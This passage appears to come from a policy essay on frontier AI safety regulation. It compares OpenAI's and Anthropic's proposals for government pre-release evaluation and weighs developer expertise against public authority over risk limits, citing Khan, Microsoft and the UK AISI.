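The same standard would be advisory under OpenAI's June blueprint but a condition of release under Anthropic's framework, published eight days later. Khan found that OpenAI's plan would require a government evaluation before release but wouldn't let the evaluator block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed a deadline. Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail.

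### Are developers writing their own rules?

Frontier developers are involved in most of these efforts. OpenAI helped found both Appia and the Frontier Model Forum, takes part in SC 42 and has its own proposal. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* objects that a handful of powerful developers currently write their own safeguards with almost no oversight. It proposes that government agencies publish a common hazard scale within six months, with required safeguards at each level, much as American agencies do for nuclear facilities and pathogen laboratories.

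Khan has a related concern about the federal centre that would evaluate models under OpenAI's blueprint. The centre would develop its methods with the companies it evaluates, and an institution that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology. Khan proposes a formal process in which the public can comment and the regulator has to give reasons for each change.

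Developers reply that they hold the expertise. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) argues that governments should build their capacity on the practices emerging in industry and involve its experts from the start, but keep authority over the requirements. Microsoft also wants mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Lehane similarly describes industry standards as a complement to federal law, not a replacement.

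The reply is right about measurement, because a committee without developers would struggle to work out how much a hacking test underestimates a model's abilities, or how quickly staff can shut down a training run spread over thousands of machines. A six-month deadline for a complete hazard scale also looks optimistic, since Khan finds no agreed methods even for measuring cyber and weapons capabilities.

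Governments can acquire expertise. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has already attracted leading technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. But AISI has no right to see the models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists this among the gaps in British law. Developers therefore know more partly because they control access to their models, which a legislature could change.

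Expertise also has little bearing on how much risk the public should accept. An engineer at OpenAI may know better than anyone that a test has an error of 8 tasks, but has no special authority to decide that a gain of 5 steps in planning a virus is tolerable. The engineer's employer would also benefit from a higher limit, such as 10 steps.

A committee could separate the two kinds of decision by writing the test, the margin formula and the halt procedure, and letting a public authority set the limit. New York's Department of Financial Services, which has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, is one regulator that might do so. If INCITS 594 instead lets each developer set the limit, the lenient developer will set it at 100.
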